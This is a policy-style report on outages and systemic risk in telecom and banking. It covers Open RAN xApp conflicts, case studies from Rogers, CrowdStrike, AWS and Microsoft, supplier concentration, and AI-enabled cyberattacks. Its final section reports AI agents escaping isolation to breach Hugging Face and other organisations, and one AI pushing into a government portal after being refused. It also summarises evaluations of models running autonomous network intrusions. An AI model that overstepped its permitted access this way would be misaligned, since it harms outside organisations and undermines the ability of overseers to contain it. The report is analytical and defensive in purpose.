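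*Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) compared managing conflicts in a network with leaving them unmanaged. Management raised total speed by 11.75 megabits per second, to about 80, and cut violations of the performance limits by 34.6 percentage points. The system intervened in 70% of cases, postponed a decision in 25% and took no action in 5%. A controller that reacted to every conflict could do worse than a more selective one, because some conflicts resolve themselves and intervening has drawbacks.

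All this evidence comes from small set-ups. *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (2026) lists earlier studies, many of which used simulations, and describes physical tests with either one or three phones. An experiment with a single base station cannot show a problem spreading from cell to cell. The results show that conflicts can make service noticeably worse, but not how often this happens in commercial networks or whether a conflict could bring one down.

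### Can operators find conflicts before installing a program?

PACIFISTA is a tool that runs each program alone in a test environment and records how it behaves. For each program, it works out F(x), the share of the time that the program chose a setting of x or less. It then compares two programs in two ways:

largest gap = max over x of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

average gap = (1/R) ∫ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| dx,

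where R is the width of the range of settings. Suppose the range is 50 blocks, and one program always chooses 10 blocks while another always chooses 15. The largest gap is 1, because at 12 blocks, say, F is 1 for the first program and 0 for the second. The average gap is only 5/50, or 0.1. If the second program chose 40 blocks instead, the largest gap would still be 1, but the average gap would rise to 0.6. The first measure is good at detecting that two programs disagree, and the second shows how badly.

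PACIFISTA makes the same comparison for results such as speed, and the operator sets a limit on how much conflict to accept. With a limit of 0.25, only one of four other test programs could run beside the most generous one, compared with three at a limit of 0.5.

The main advantage is that each program needs testing only once in each set of conditions. A hundred programs form 4,950 pairs, far too many to test together in every combination of settings. But the method compares programs two at a time, so it could miss a problem that appears only when three run at once.

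The tool also could not predict how much speed users would lose. Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, added this. When two programs set the same control, the setting in force is always the latest one, so a program that sends commands more often has more influence. If program i sends a command every τᵢ seconds, its weight is

wᵢ = (1/τᵢ) / Σ(1/τⱼ),

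and the predicted behaviour of the whole is the weighted average w₁F₁ + w₂F₂. An energy program that acts every 2 seconds therefore has a weight of 5/6 against a speed program that acts every 10. If both act equally often, the setting swings between them. Even then, one can dominate through timing alone. If the second program's command always arrives just after the first one's, the first has almost no effect. By the same logic, a supplier could make its program prevail simply by having it send commands more often.

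The predictions for speed were good, with a gap of at most 0.17 between the predicted and measured curves. For block allocation, the gap reached 0.45 in one of the three tests. The experiment used one base station, three phones and two programs.

A more basic weakness is the assumption that a program behaves the same alongside other programs as it does alone. In the example with cells A and B, each program reacts to conditions the other has just changed, so testing either one alone would have missed the loop. The researchers acknowledge that accuracy may fall when programs strongly influence each other.

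Another approach is to try each decision on a digital twin first. The Thai operator True says it is using this idea on its 5G network. But a twin can drift from the real network, which makes decisions based on it worse. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) tests a system that keeps a running average of the twin's recent prediction errors and factors that average into its choice of power setting. Its choices fell short of the best possible ones by 0.017 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.159 for an earlier method that also used a twin.

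### When the readings are wrong

All these methods rely on correct measurements. If a faulty counter shows a packed stadium as empty, an energy-saving program may turn off the stadium's cell even though the program is working as designed.

An attacker could also falsify the readings. On small laboratory networks, security researchers used a hostile program with access to the controller's database to slightly alter stored radio measurements. An AI program that read them misjudged the interference. The attack requires access to the controller, but an open controller runs software from many companies, and one compromised supplier might be enough to provide that access. AT&T's technology chief, Jeremy Legg, told Reuters that the security of outside software is an industry problem that AT&T cannot solve by itself.

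Some inputs come from outside the network altogether. Deutsche Telekom's agent learns about crowds partly from social media, so a convincing announcement of a concert that doesn't exist might lead it to prepare for people who never come. The company says that the agent automatically verifies what it finds. (This example is hypothetical, and a later section covers attacks in more detail.)

### How one change can reach every customer

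A badly tuned antenna affects the people near it, but a fault in the *core*, the central servers that check SIM cards, locate phones and route calls, can affect the whole country. Clubic's *Panne Orange et Sosh* compares antennas to post-office counters and the core to the sorting centre. If the core fails, a phone may still receive a signal from an antenna but have no service.

Operators also run many identical machines, so that a command that works on one should work on all. That makes maintenance much quicker, but one bad command can break every machine.

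About 11,800 emergency calls, or 11% of the total, failed during an outage at Orange on 2 June 2021, according to Alliancy's *Orange frappé par une panne nationale de son réseau mobile* (2026). Silicon's *Numéros d'urgence* summarises the French government's inquiry. Engineers were restoring call routes after maintenance on servers that carried many emergency calls. They ran a command on one server and, a few minutes later, on all of them. The command reopened a route that led nowhere and triggered a software bug. Calls piled up in the servers' memory until the servers restarted repeatedly and the engineers could no longer control them.

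Orange's engineers first tried the commands on one server, but the calls presumably took longer than a few minutes to pile up. Orange had not tried the commands on its test system because it did not consider the job sensitive, and that system could not simulate rising traffic anyway. Ordinary software and procedures failed in this case.

### Optus, September 2025

On 18 September 2025, an upgrade to a firewall, which filters network traffic, stopped many Optus customers from reaching Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number. More than 450 emergency calls failed over almost 14 hours, according to Information Age's *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* (2026). An independent review commissioned by Optus found that a series of failures led to both the outage and the slow recovery, and it traced the outage to a software update, according to The Business Times' *Australian regulator commences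 court proceedings against Singtel's Optus* (2026).

Information Age and The Business Times connect two deaths with the 2025 Optus outage, while iTnews' *Optus' 13-hour outage in 2025 lands it back in court* gives four. In July 2026 the Australian regulator took Optus to court over 1,005 alleged breaches of its emergency-call duties, each with a maximum penalty of A$250,000. The reported findings and allegations concern ordinary network software and procedures and do not involve AI.

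iTnews reports that Optus had already lost emergency calls in November 2023, when a safety preset in its routers triggered. This recalls Perrow's warning about safety devices. The Straits Times' *Australia vows to bolster resilience of telco networks after Optus outage* reports that another fault disrupted Optus voice calls for 76 minutes in several states and territories in September 2026. The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends* reports that an Australian Senate inquiry has since urged the government to consider taking over Triple Zero, which Telstra runs.

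### Orange, October 2026

Orange's mobile network failed on 21 October 2026 from about 11:20 until 21:00. Cybernews' *Orange denies PHP link following outage and doubles data for affected customers* reports that Orange blamed equipment in its new core network and ruled out a cyberattack. Orange has not explained why the equipment failed. ChannelNews' *Panne générale chez Orange et Sosh* (2026) quotes Orange as saying it did not yet understand the cause.

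The French news site Numerama gave a fuller explanation, which Journal de l'économie's *« J'ai retrouvé du signal en pleine panne Orange »* (2026) repeats. By this account, Orange tried to move some customers to the new core that morning, but the move failed and they could not connect to either the new core or the old one. Orange has not confirmed this.

The extent of the harm is also uncertain. ChannelNews reports 21.6 million affected customers, but Alliancy gives that figure as Orange's total number of mobile customers in France and quotes the company as saying that only some had problems. Orange said emergency calls still worked, but WebTimeMedias' *Panne géante du réseau mobile d’Orange* reports disrupted access to emergency numbers, and several local authorities told people to use another network or a landline.

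Nothing that Orange has disclosed points to AI, although nobody can completely rule it out until the company explains the failure.

If Numerama is right, the outage also shows why repairing a core can take so long. Orange had to reconnect customers' lines individually at first and then in groups. If a core could register 1,000 phones a second, ten million phones would need almost three hours, and longer if repeated attempts by phones overloaded it again. During the outage, some customers could make calls by switching to the older 3G network, which Orange is dismantling. (The next section looks at how telecommunications failures affect other industries, including the 2022 outage at the Canadian operator Rogers.)

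### Would AI make such outages more likely?

AI may make each network change safer and still cause more outages, because it can make so many more changes. Suppose, for illustration, that staff make 100 changes a week and one change in 10,000 causes a serious outage. The operator can expect an outage about every two years. If an AI agent makes 10,000 changes a week and each is a tenth as likely to cause an outage, the operator can expect one every ten weeks. This comparison matters mainly for changes to the network's core or changes that an agent copies to thousands of masts, because most changes to a single antenna could never cause a national outage.

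Speed also affects how far a mistake spreads before anyone notices. If an agent updates 100 masts a minute and a fault in the update takes half an hour to appear, the agent will have changed 3,000 masts by then. A team that updates two a minute would have changed 60.

Software that works quickly can also reverse a mistake quickly. A quick reversal might have shortened the Optus outage, but it would probably not have helped Orange in 2021, because the servers no longer responded to commands.

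Operators mention human approval more readily than any other safeguard, but its value depends on which changes count as critical. In 2021, Orange's engineers themselves ran the command that cut off emergency calls, during a job the company did not consider sensitive. A rule like Deutsche Telekom's, which requires human approval for critical changes, might therefore not have applied to that command.

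## How does a failure spread through shared suppliers and between sectors?

Banks, phone companies and airlines buy computing, software and connections from many of the same suppliers, so one supplier's fault can stop all of them at once. A fault can also pass from one industry to another, for example when a phone network fails and shops can no longer take debit cards. The best-documented cases involve ordinary software and equipment, not AI, but banks' AI runs on the same clouds and networks and also depends on additional suppliers.

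### The five layers behind a bank's AI

A bank that wants a chatbot or a tool for reading documents usually buys one, because few banks have the money or staff to train a large model. The seller has its own suppliers. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) divides the supply chain for generative AI into five layers.

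| Layer | What it provides | Companies the report names |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors for training and running models | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, TSMC |
| Cloud | Rented computers and storage | Amazon, Alibaba, Google, Microsoft |
| Training data | The text, images and records that models learn from | None |
| Models | Large models that a supplier has already trained | OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, DeepSeek and others |
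| Applications | The tools that staff and customers use | None |

Chips are the most concentrated layer of the AI supply chain. A few companies also dominate cloud computing, because they invested early and customers find it expensive to leave. In the data layer, a company with many users collects more data, which improves its service and attracts still more users. Models cost so much to develop that few companies can compete, although open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers, may reduce this concentration. Concentration in applications varies by use.

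Some companies now sell chips, cloud services and models together, which is convenient but makes it harder to switch suppliers. A bank might also replace its model with one from a rival supplier and find that both run in the same cloud.

How quickly a failure reaches the bank varies widely by layer. If chip deliveries stopped, existing data centres would keep running and the shortage would cause harm over months. Flawed data causes harm when someone uses it to train or update a model. But when the cloud, the model or the application stops, the bank's service stops too.

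Suppose each of those three works 99.9% of the time, so each is down for almost nine hours a year. If they fail at unrelated times, the bank's service works about 99.7% of the time (0.999³) and is down for about 26 hours a year, even though every supplier has met its promised uptime.

### Critical, concentrated and hard to replace

Under the Financial Stability Board's definition, an AI service is *critical* to a bank if its failure could seriously impair the bank's survival, essential operations or ability to meet its main legal duties. *Concentration* means that many institutions rely on one or a few providers. *Substitutability* is how easily they could switch to another. Whether a dependency poses a systemic risk depends on all three and on how quickly the service could recover.

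If a hundred banks use the same chatbot to draft marketing emails, concentration is high, but losing the chatbot for a day would do little harm. The failure of a model used by only the five largest banks in a country to approve payments could stop much of the country's spending if they needed six months to replace it.

The report suggests several indicators that supervisors could collect:

- the share of firms' AI applications that outside suppliers provide;
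- registers of critical AI services and their providers;
- the number of critical AI services that depend on one provider or on closely connected ones;
- the number of systemically important institutions whose critical operations use third-party AI;
- serious incidents at AI suppliers, as reported by the firms that use them;
- the price and performance of rival services, as a guide to substitutability.

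Even if two AI models have similar prices and test scores, a bank may not be able to switch between them quickly, because it would still have to test the new model on its own customers and connect it to its own systems.

Supervisors know little about most of this. The board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses. Fewer than half of the respondents collected data on AI every year, and none did so more often. Some asked firms which AI services were critical, but there was little sign that any examined in depth how easily those services could be replaced. Even counting suppliers is difficult, because some firms call a bought model they have modified "third-party" and others call it "internally developed".

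The UK has some of the best published figures. Between 2022 and 2024, the top three model providers' share of all providers named by firms rose from 18% to 44%. The three largest cloud companies' share rose only slightly, from about three-quarters in 2024 to 79% in 2026. In 2026, third-party AI made up 53% of high-materiality systems, according to Wraight's article on the survey. The third-party share in the 2024 survey was 33%, but that was of all AI uses, so the two figures do not show a trend.

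If the three cloud companies had equal shares of that 79%, two cloud relationships picked at random would have a 21% chance (3 × 0.263²) of involving the same one of the three. Unequal shares would raise that chance. The real overlap is probably greater still, because a bank may buy software from a small company that rents computers from one of the three.

There seems to be no comparable survey of telecommunications operators' AI suppliers. The nearest measure is the market for radio network equipment, with or without AI. The market researcher Dell'Oro estimates that five manufacturers (Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia, ZTE and Samsung) have made more than 90% of worldwide sales in recent years.

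### Rogers, July 2022

Early on 8 July 2022, engineers at Rogers, one of Canada's largest phone and internet companies, were on the sixth of seven stages of an upgrade to its core network. Rogers told the Canadian telecoms regulator that the engineers had removed a filter from some of its routers, the machines that direct internet traffic. The filter had limited how many routes those routers passed on. Without it, they overloaded the core routers with routes, and the core network stopped working within minutes.

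Rogers' mobile and fixed-line services shared the same core network, so its failure cut off more than 12 million customers. Rogers' engineers also lost access to the routers, because the management network they used to control them depended on the core. Many of the engineers' phones used Rogers too. Xona Partners, a consultancy that reviewed the outage for the regulator, found that the engineers needed about 14 hours to identify the cause. The outage lasted about 26 hours.

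Interac runs Canada's debit card network and a popular service for sending money between bank accounts. It relied on Rogers for its connections, so when the Rogers network failed, debit payments and transfers failed across the country. Customers could be unable to pay even if their bank had no fault and their phone was on another network. Interac later said it would add a second network supplier.

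A phone that has no signal from its own company can make an emergency call through another company's mast. Emergency calls failed because Rogers' masts were still transmitting, so many phones stayed connected to a network that could not carry the call.

Rogers rated the upgrade as high-risk when it began. But its scoring method lowered the risk rating after earlier successes, so after five smooth stages Rogers rated the sixth as low-risk and gave it less scrutiny. The sixth stage involved different commands, so the earlier successes were weak evidence that it would go smoothly.

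### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system so that it can watch for attacks on the rest of the computer. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers a small file of new detection instructions. The instructions relied on 21 pieces of information, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the twenty-first, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Many computers crashed each time they restarted.

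According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, its tests missed the mismatch because earlier files had accepted any value for the twenty-first item, so the program never needed to look for it. A checking tool also wrongly assumed that all 21 items would be there. Customers could delay new versions of the program itself, but these smaller files went to everyone at once.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but CrowdStrike's customers included many airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The London Stock Exchange kept trading, but its service for publishing company news stopped for a time.

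Withdrawing the file did not repair computers that had already crashed, and staff had to fix many of them by hand. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2 million hours of work. The faulty file was not an AI model, although CrowdStrike uses machine learning to detect attacks. The outage is an example of Perrow's warning that safety devices can themselves cause accidents.

### Amazon, October 2025

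Amazon's published summary describes how automated programs at Amazon Web Services disabled a database in northern Virginia on 20 October 2025 by interfering with one another. The programs followed fixed rules and did not use AI.

Computers find an online service through the domain name system, the internet's address book. Amazon's DynamoDB database runs on so many machines that Amazon uses software to keep its entry up to date. One program writes plans that list the addresses to use, and three copies of another program apply the plans. The copies work independently so that the job continues if one fails.

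1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, began to apply it, and then ran unusually slowly.
2. Meanwhile, another copy applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones.
3. The slow copy finally reached the database's main entry and replaced the new plan with its own, which was by then out of date.
4. The other copy's clean-up deleted that plan because it was so old, and every address for the database disappeared.

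The automation could not repair the empty entry, so engineers repaired it by hand, and the database was back after nearly three hours. But Amazon's system for starting virtual computers used the database to track its physical machines, and many of those records had expired. The system tried to renew them all at once and could not finish before more expired. Later, automatic health checks repeatedly removed working capacity and put it back, until engineers turned that function off. Full recovery took more than 14 hours.

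Customers of Lloyds Bank and Halifax in Britain and users of the US payment app Venmo had trouble using their accounts. The AI search service Perplexity also went down, although nothing was wrong with its models.

The slow copy had made the right check, but too early. An AI agent could make the same mistake if it reads the state of a system, spends a minute deciding what to do and then acts. A longer gap between checking and acting would make the mistake more likely.

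### Microsoft 365, 12 November 2026

Microsoft runs email for many organisations through Exchange Online. In July 2026 it installed a fix on the gateway servers that carry traffic to this and other services. The fix had a defect that, under heavy load, could make a server run out of processing power and memory and stop responding. According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Microsoft installed the fix gradually over several weeks, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Load tests missed the defect because they used different traffic and weaker machines with fewer processor cores.

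Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) names three conditions that together exposed the defect on 12 November: reduced capacity, extra traffic from its chat and meeting service Teams, and the daily peak in North America. It adds that this combination would normally have been harmless. About 15 hours earlier, Teams had switched to the gateway that Exchange Online uses, as a routine measure. About 14% of the gateway's capacity was offline, which the final report attributes to planned maintenance, but Charles Lamanna, the executive who first explained the outage, blamed an unrelated issue from the previous day.

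With 14% of servers missing, each of the others must carry about 16% more (1/0.86), before counting any traffic from Teams. As servers began to fail, the system passed their work to the rest, as in the earlier ten-server example. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers had stopped responding, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. If only 20% still work, each must carry five times its usual load. Barriers that should have kept the problem in one part of the network also failed, so it spread worldwide.

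El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that the outage began at 16:20 UTC, but Microsoft took until 19:20 to establish that it was short of servers rather than facing a surge in traffic. Restarted servers then received a backlog of requests and failed again. The usual tools could not quickly undo a change from July, so engineers had to write a new fix. They took each server out of service, restarted it, installed the fix, restarted it again and put it back into service.

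According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), the disruption ended at 16:10 UTC the next day, after 23 hours and 50 minutes. Exchange Online normally kept trying to deliver a message for 24 hours, but Microsoft extended this limit to 48 hours during the outage. It found no permanently lost business messages.

In Britain, the outage affected hundreds of hospitals, GP practices and community services. Some hospitals cancelled operations and some staff went back to paper records. In the United States, law enforcement agencies had trouble processing bail payments. International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) also cites an estimate by the Anderson Economic Group, a US consultancy, of about $7 billion in losses. The outage also disrupted AI tools from other companies. Software that lets OpenAI's and Anthropic's models search a customer's Microsoft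 email returned errors because the email service was down.

### Air traffic control, 13 November 2026

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) connects its radar and radio sites to its control centres through a telecommunications network run by the defence contractor L3Harris. The network failed on 13 November while L3Harris was replacing copper lines with optical fibre.

FAA administrator Bryan Bedford testified that the failure began at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas (FedScoop, *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*). A technician had tried to install a new router there on 21 October and given up. When he returned on 13 November, he did not know that the main fibre line had a fault, which kept the router from configuring itself properly. He forced the installation through, and signals from a backup copper line flooded the network.

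The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, more than older equipment could handle. Communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft at high altitude. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground* (2026), the problem sometimes affected both primary and backup lines. A backup line protects against a break in the primary line but may not help when their shared network is overloaded.

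The FAA stopped departures nationwide that afternoon and lifted the order at 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when it began. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that controllers brought the aircraft down safely using the radio frequencies and radar feeds that still worked.

The FAA recorded about 12,462 cancelled flights on 13 November, while ABC News cited 9,132 from the tracking site FlightAware. Both figures include cancellations not directly caused by the ground stop. Reuters reported more than 18,000 cancellations over three days, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026).

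The companies involved dispute the cause. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router and says it has asked the manufacturer, Juniper, to change the software. Juniper's owner, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, told the Associated Press that it had received no such request. It had earlier said that the routers "did not fail", according to Tom's Hardware, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026). Bedford's findings are preliminary, and on 2 December Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked for an independent investigation of L3Harris's management of the network.

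L3Harris says it has completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control. But it had told lawmakers that only 69 of 400 upgraded routers were in operation, so experience with the new equipment may have been much more limited than that record suggests.

### JPMorgan Chase, 16 November 2026

The following Monday, customers of JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had trouble reaching their accounts and making payments. The bank blamed a bug in a hardware system on its own premises. Its spokesman said, "This is not a systemic issue" (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*). He said other banks might have noticed slowness only in transactions involving JPMorgan. By the evening, payments were going through normally.

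Customers of Bank of America, Citigroup and the payment network Zelle could also face delays, even though all three were working. If a bank holds a tenth of a country's accounts and payments link accounts at random, 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of all payments involve that bank. An outage at a large bank therefore affects many customers of other banks, even when those banks' own systems keep working.

JPMorgan has said much less about its failure than Microsoft or the FAA have about theirs. According to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*, an FBI official told Fox Business that the problem came from software the bank had released earlier that day.

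### Did AI-driven patching cause the November outages?

Government officials and company leaders said that the three large failures, which happened within five days, were unrelated, according to Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers*. Many people had suspected a common cause because the failures came so close together. The FAA found no evidence of a cyberattack, and Microsoft and JPMorgan both ruled one out. Outlook India reports that there was also no evidence of a coordinated attack.

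A different suspicion concerns AI. The Guardian reported the view of cybersecurity specialists that models from Anthropic and OpenAI now find flaws in software faster than companies can safely repair them, which raises the risk of mistakes during maintenance. (The next section looks at how AI affects the pace of patching in general.)

This explanation fits the FAA's failure poorly. Bedford and L3Harris both describe a planned equipment upgrade involving a router and a fibre line, not a software patch. The company behind the FAA's new AI-enhanced planning tool also denied any connection to the failure, according to *FAA issues nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports* (Rose, Kim and Chappell, 2026).

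Microsoft's failure began with a fix, but the company installed it over several weeks in July and it then ran for months, so it does not look like a rushed repair. Microsoft said early on that the outage was "not related to cyber or AI", and El Cronista reports that it later ruled out the use of AI tools. Microsoft sells AI, so it has an interest in denying that AI was involved, but its technical account explains the failure without AI.

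JPMorgan's case is the least settled, because a software release that day could equally have been a security patch or a new feature. Testing the theory would require evidence of what the release contained and why the bank issued it.

Coincidence is also a plausible explanation for a cluster of outages. Suppose 24 outages a year make headlines, and they happen at unrelated times. Any particular three have about a 0.06% chance of falling within five days of one another. But 24 outages form 2,024 groups of three, so chance alone would produce about one such cluster a year. With 12 outages a year, a cluster would occur by chance about once every eight years.

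### Would AI make failures like these more likely?

According to the published accounts, AI caused none of these failures. This is only mildly reassuring, because few companies had yet let AI make changes to their core systems.

The cases show how AI would fail along with other systems. Perplexity and the email tools from OpenAI and Anthropic stopped working because of ordinary faults in systems they depended on. A bank that used an AI agent to handle customers' emails would have lost both the agent and the email on the same day. Some British hospital staff could go back to paper because they still knew how, but a bank that has let an agent do a job for five years may have nobody left who can do it by hand.

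An AI agent that learns from past changes could also rely too heavily on earlier success, a mistake that helped cause two of these outages. Rogers gave its change a lower risk score because earlier stages had gone well, and Microsoft's fix had run for over three months without visible harm. The agent could become similarly overconfident because almost all the changes in its data will have gone well. These cases don't show how often that would happen, because they are famous failures and nobody has counted the similar changes that caused no trouble.

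### Are large suppliers still safer?

There is a good case for using large suppliers, because they can afford spare data centres, specialist engineers and overnight staff that most banks could not match. The Financial Stability Board accepts that well-resourced third parties can improve firms' resilience to cyberattacks and breakdowns. It also warns that using too many providers can make a firm's systems too complex to manage well. Owning a system does not guarantee resilience either, since JPMorgan's outage came from equipment on its own premises.

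Average reliability does not measure how many firms fail at the same time. Suppose that 100 equal banks each run their own systems, which are down for 20 hours a year at unrelated times. If they all move to one cloud service that is down for 5 hours a year, total downtime falls from 2,000 bank-hours a year to 500. But all 100 banks are now down during the same five hours, whereas before the move even ten would almost never have been down at once.

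If harm grows in proportion to the number of banks down, the shared cloud is four times better than separate systems. But harm may grow faster than that, because a customer whose bank is down can use another bank's card only if that bank still works. If harm grows with the square of the number of banks down, the shared cloud is about 20 times worse.

Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and a bank choosing a supplier has little reason to find out. It benefits from the cloud's better record whatever the other 99 banks do, and most of the harm from failing together falls on customers and the wider economy.

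## How does AI change attacks on this infrastructure and its defence?

The failures in the previous section were accidents, but attackers can use the same shared software and suppliers to hit many institutions, and AI has made this cheaper. Most of the targets are ordinary programs, such as operating systems and web browsers, and both attackers and defenders use AI to look for weaknesses in them. In a few recent cases, AI agents also broke into other organisations' computers without being told to.

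### Why one flaw can expose many banks at once

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets an outsider make software do something its owner did not allow. An *exploit* is a method or program that takes advantage of the flaw, and a *patch* is an update that removes it. Skilled people used to need days or weeks to build a working exploit. Frontier models can do it in minutes or hours, according to the *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for risks to the financial system as a whole.

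Anthropic gave only selected users access to its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, even when non-experts used it, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026). (The claim originally came from Anthropic.)

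Suppose 100 banks use the same program, and its maker publishes a patch that the banks install at a steady rate over 30 days. Attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. If they take 20 days to produce an exploit this way, 67 banks will have installed the patch by then and 33 will still be exposed. If they take two hours, almost all 100 will be exposed, even though the banks are patching at the same rate.

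AI also makes the period before a patch more dangerous. According to the ESRB, researchers who find a flaw usually give the software's maker 90 days to fix it before they publish. This works only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. If the chance that someone else finds it is 1% a week, the chance over 13 weeks is about 12%. If AI makes flaws easier to find and raises the weekly chance to 10%, the chance over 13 weeks is about 75%.

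An exploit for shared software can therefore make many of the systems that use it fail at once. The IMF thinks this danger is lower for now because the most capable AI models are not widely available, and because software written specially for finance is harder to attack than open-source software, whose code anyone can study. It expects both protections to weaken quickly.

### Patch slowly or patch fast

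Banks test patches before installing them because a bad patch can stop the system it was supposed to protect, as CrowdStrike's faulty security update did in 2024. But testing takes time, and an attacker may exploit the flaw the patch fixes before testing is finished.

An example with invented numbers shows how AI affects this choice. Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage, and each day of testing halves that chance. A successful attack does ten times as much damage as an outage. If a is the chance of an attack on any one day and d is the number of days of testing, then

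expected damage = 10 × a × d + 0.02 × 0.5^d,

measured in outages. The bank should choose the d that makes this as small as possible. Suppose AI then quadruples a.

| | a = 0.01% | a = 0.04% |
|---|---|---|
| Best testing time | 4 days | 2 days |
| Chance that the patch causes an outage | 0.125% | 0.5% |
| Chance of an attack during testing | 0.04% | 0.08% |

Even a bank that makes the best possible choice ends up with more attacks and more outages. With 1,000 patches a year, it can expect five outages from patching instead of about one, or ten if AI also doubles the number of flaws that need patches.

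The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without such a calculation. The Bank set out three scenarios for the coming years, and in all of them banks have to patch faster and more often, which increases errors and the risk of disruption. (The earlier section found little evidence that rushed patching caused the outages of November 2026.)

Staff can also run out of time. A team that can safely install 100 patches a week keeps up with 90 new ones, but if 130 arrive each week, the backlog grows by 30 a week and exceeds 1,500 within a year. The ESRB warns that a bank in this position may have to choose between leaving serious flaws open and testing patches less. Fixing the most exposed systems first, such as those that connect directly to the internet, eases this choice but does not remove it.

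### How well can models attack a network?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured how far models can get in a network attack on their own. One test simulates a company network in which the attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulated attack on a company, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. Later that month OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Neither model could complete a second simulation, an attack on the control system of an industrial plant. In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the industrial attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the company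 attack in 6 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to rank these models. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so GPT-5.5 could well be as good at this task as the first version of Mythos Preview. The improvement since Opus 4.6 is harder to attribute to chance, because AISI also counted how many steps each model completed.

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed 97% of the time. On a real bank's network, though, the first failed attempt might alert the security staff. AISI's simulated networks had no staff defending them, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests show that models can link many steps together against a weakly defended network, but they don't show how well models would do against a large bank.

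The Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, cites AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 as evidence of a "step change in cyber capability". In its July report, the Bank says models still lack some of what they would need for reliable, covert attacks on defended targets, but it thinks further progress could narrow that gap quickly.

### Agents that nobody told to attack

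In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a large group of its own AI agents. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but some of them broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data online. *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The Hindustan Times reports that models from Anthropic and Meta have also used the internet to hack other organisations. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) mentions an AI system that got into an Australian government portal after the portal denied its first request.

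OpenAI had given its agents hacking tasks, so the Hugging Face breach is weak evidence about what an ordinary customer-service agent would do. It is more relevant to banks that use AI agents to test their own defences. Such an agent has hacking skills and permission to use them, and it works on a network connected to many other companies. A bank's test could accidentally disrupt a supplier that a hundred other banks use.

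Harm of this kind involves both of the properties defined in the first section. OpenAI's test caused harm even though no outsider had attacked OpenAI. For Hugging Face, the result was an ordinary security breach, which the company had to defend against just as it would if a criminal had caused it.

### The South Korean banks

The other recent case involves a human attacker. CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in a hack on South Korean banks (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Reuters in the Khaleej Times, 2026).

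The Reuters article does not say how much of the work the AI did or what damage the banks suffered. Those details matter because an attacker who uses AI to tidy up a few scripts gains far less than one whose agent moves through a network on its own. CrowdStrike also sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in drawing attention to them. If its account is right, the case shows that an attacker can combine tools from different countries, so one company's restrictions cover only part of an attack.

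### What the authorities concluded

Financial authorities published five main assessments between May and August 2026. They agree that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper and that shared software could spread the damage, but they differ over what attackers can already do. The ESRB says frontier models can carry out fully automated attacks on complex systems. The Bank of England calls the models' abilities uneven and says this limits their use for fully autonomous attacks. AISI's results fit the Bank's description better, since the networks the models took over had no active defenders.

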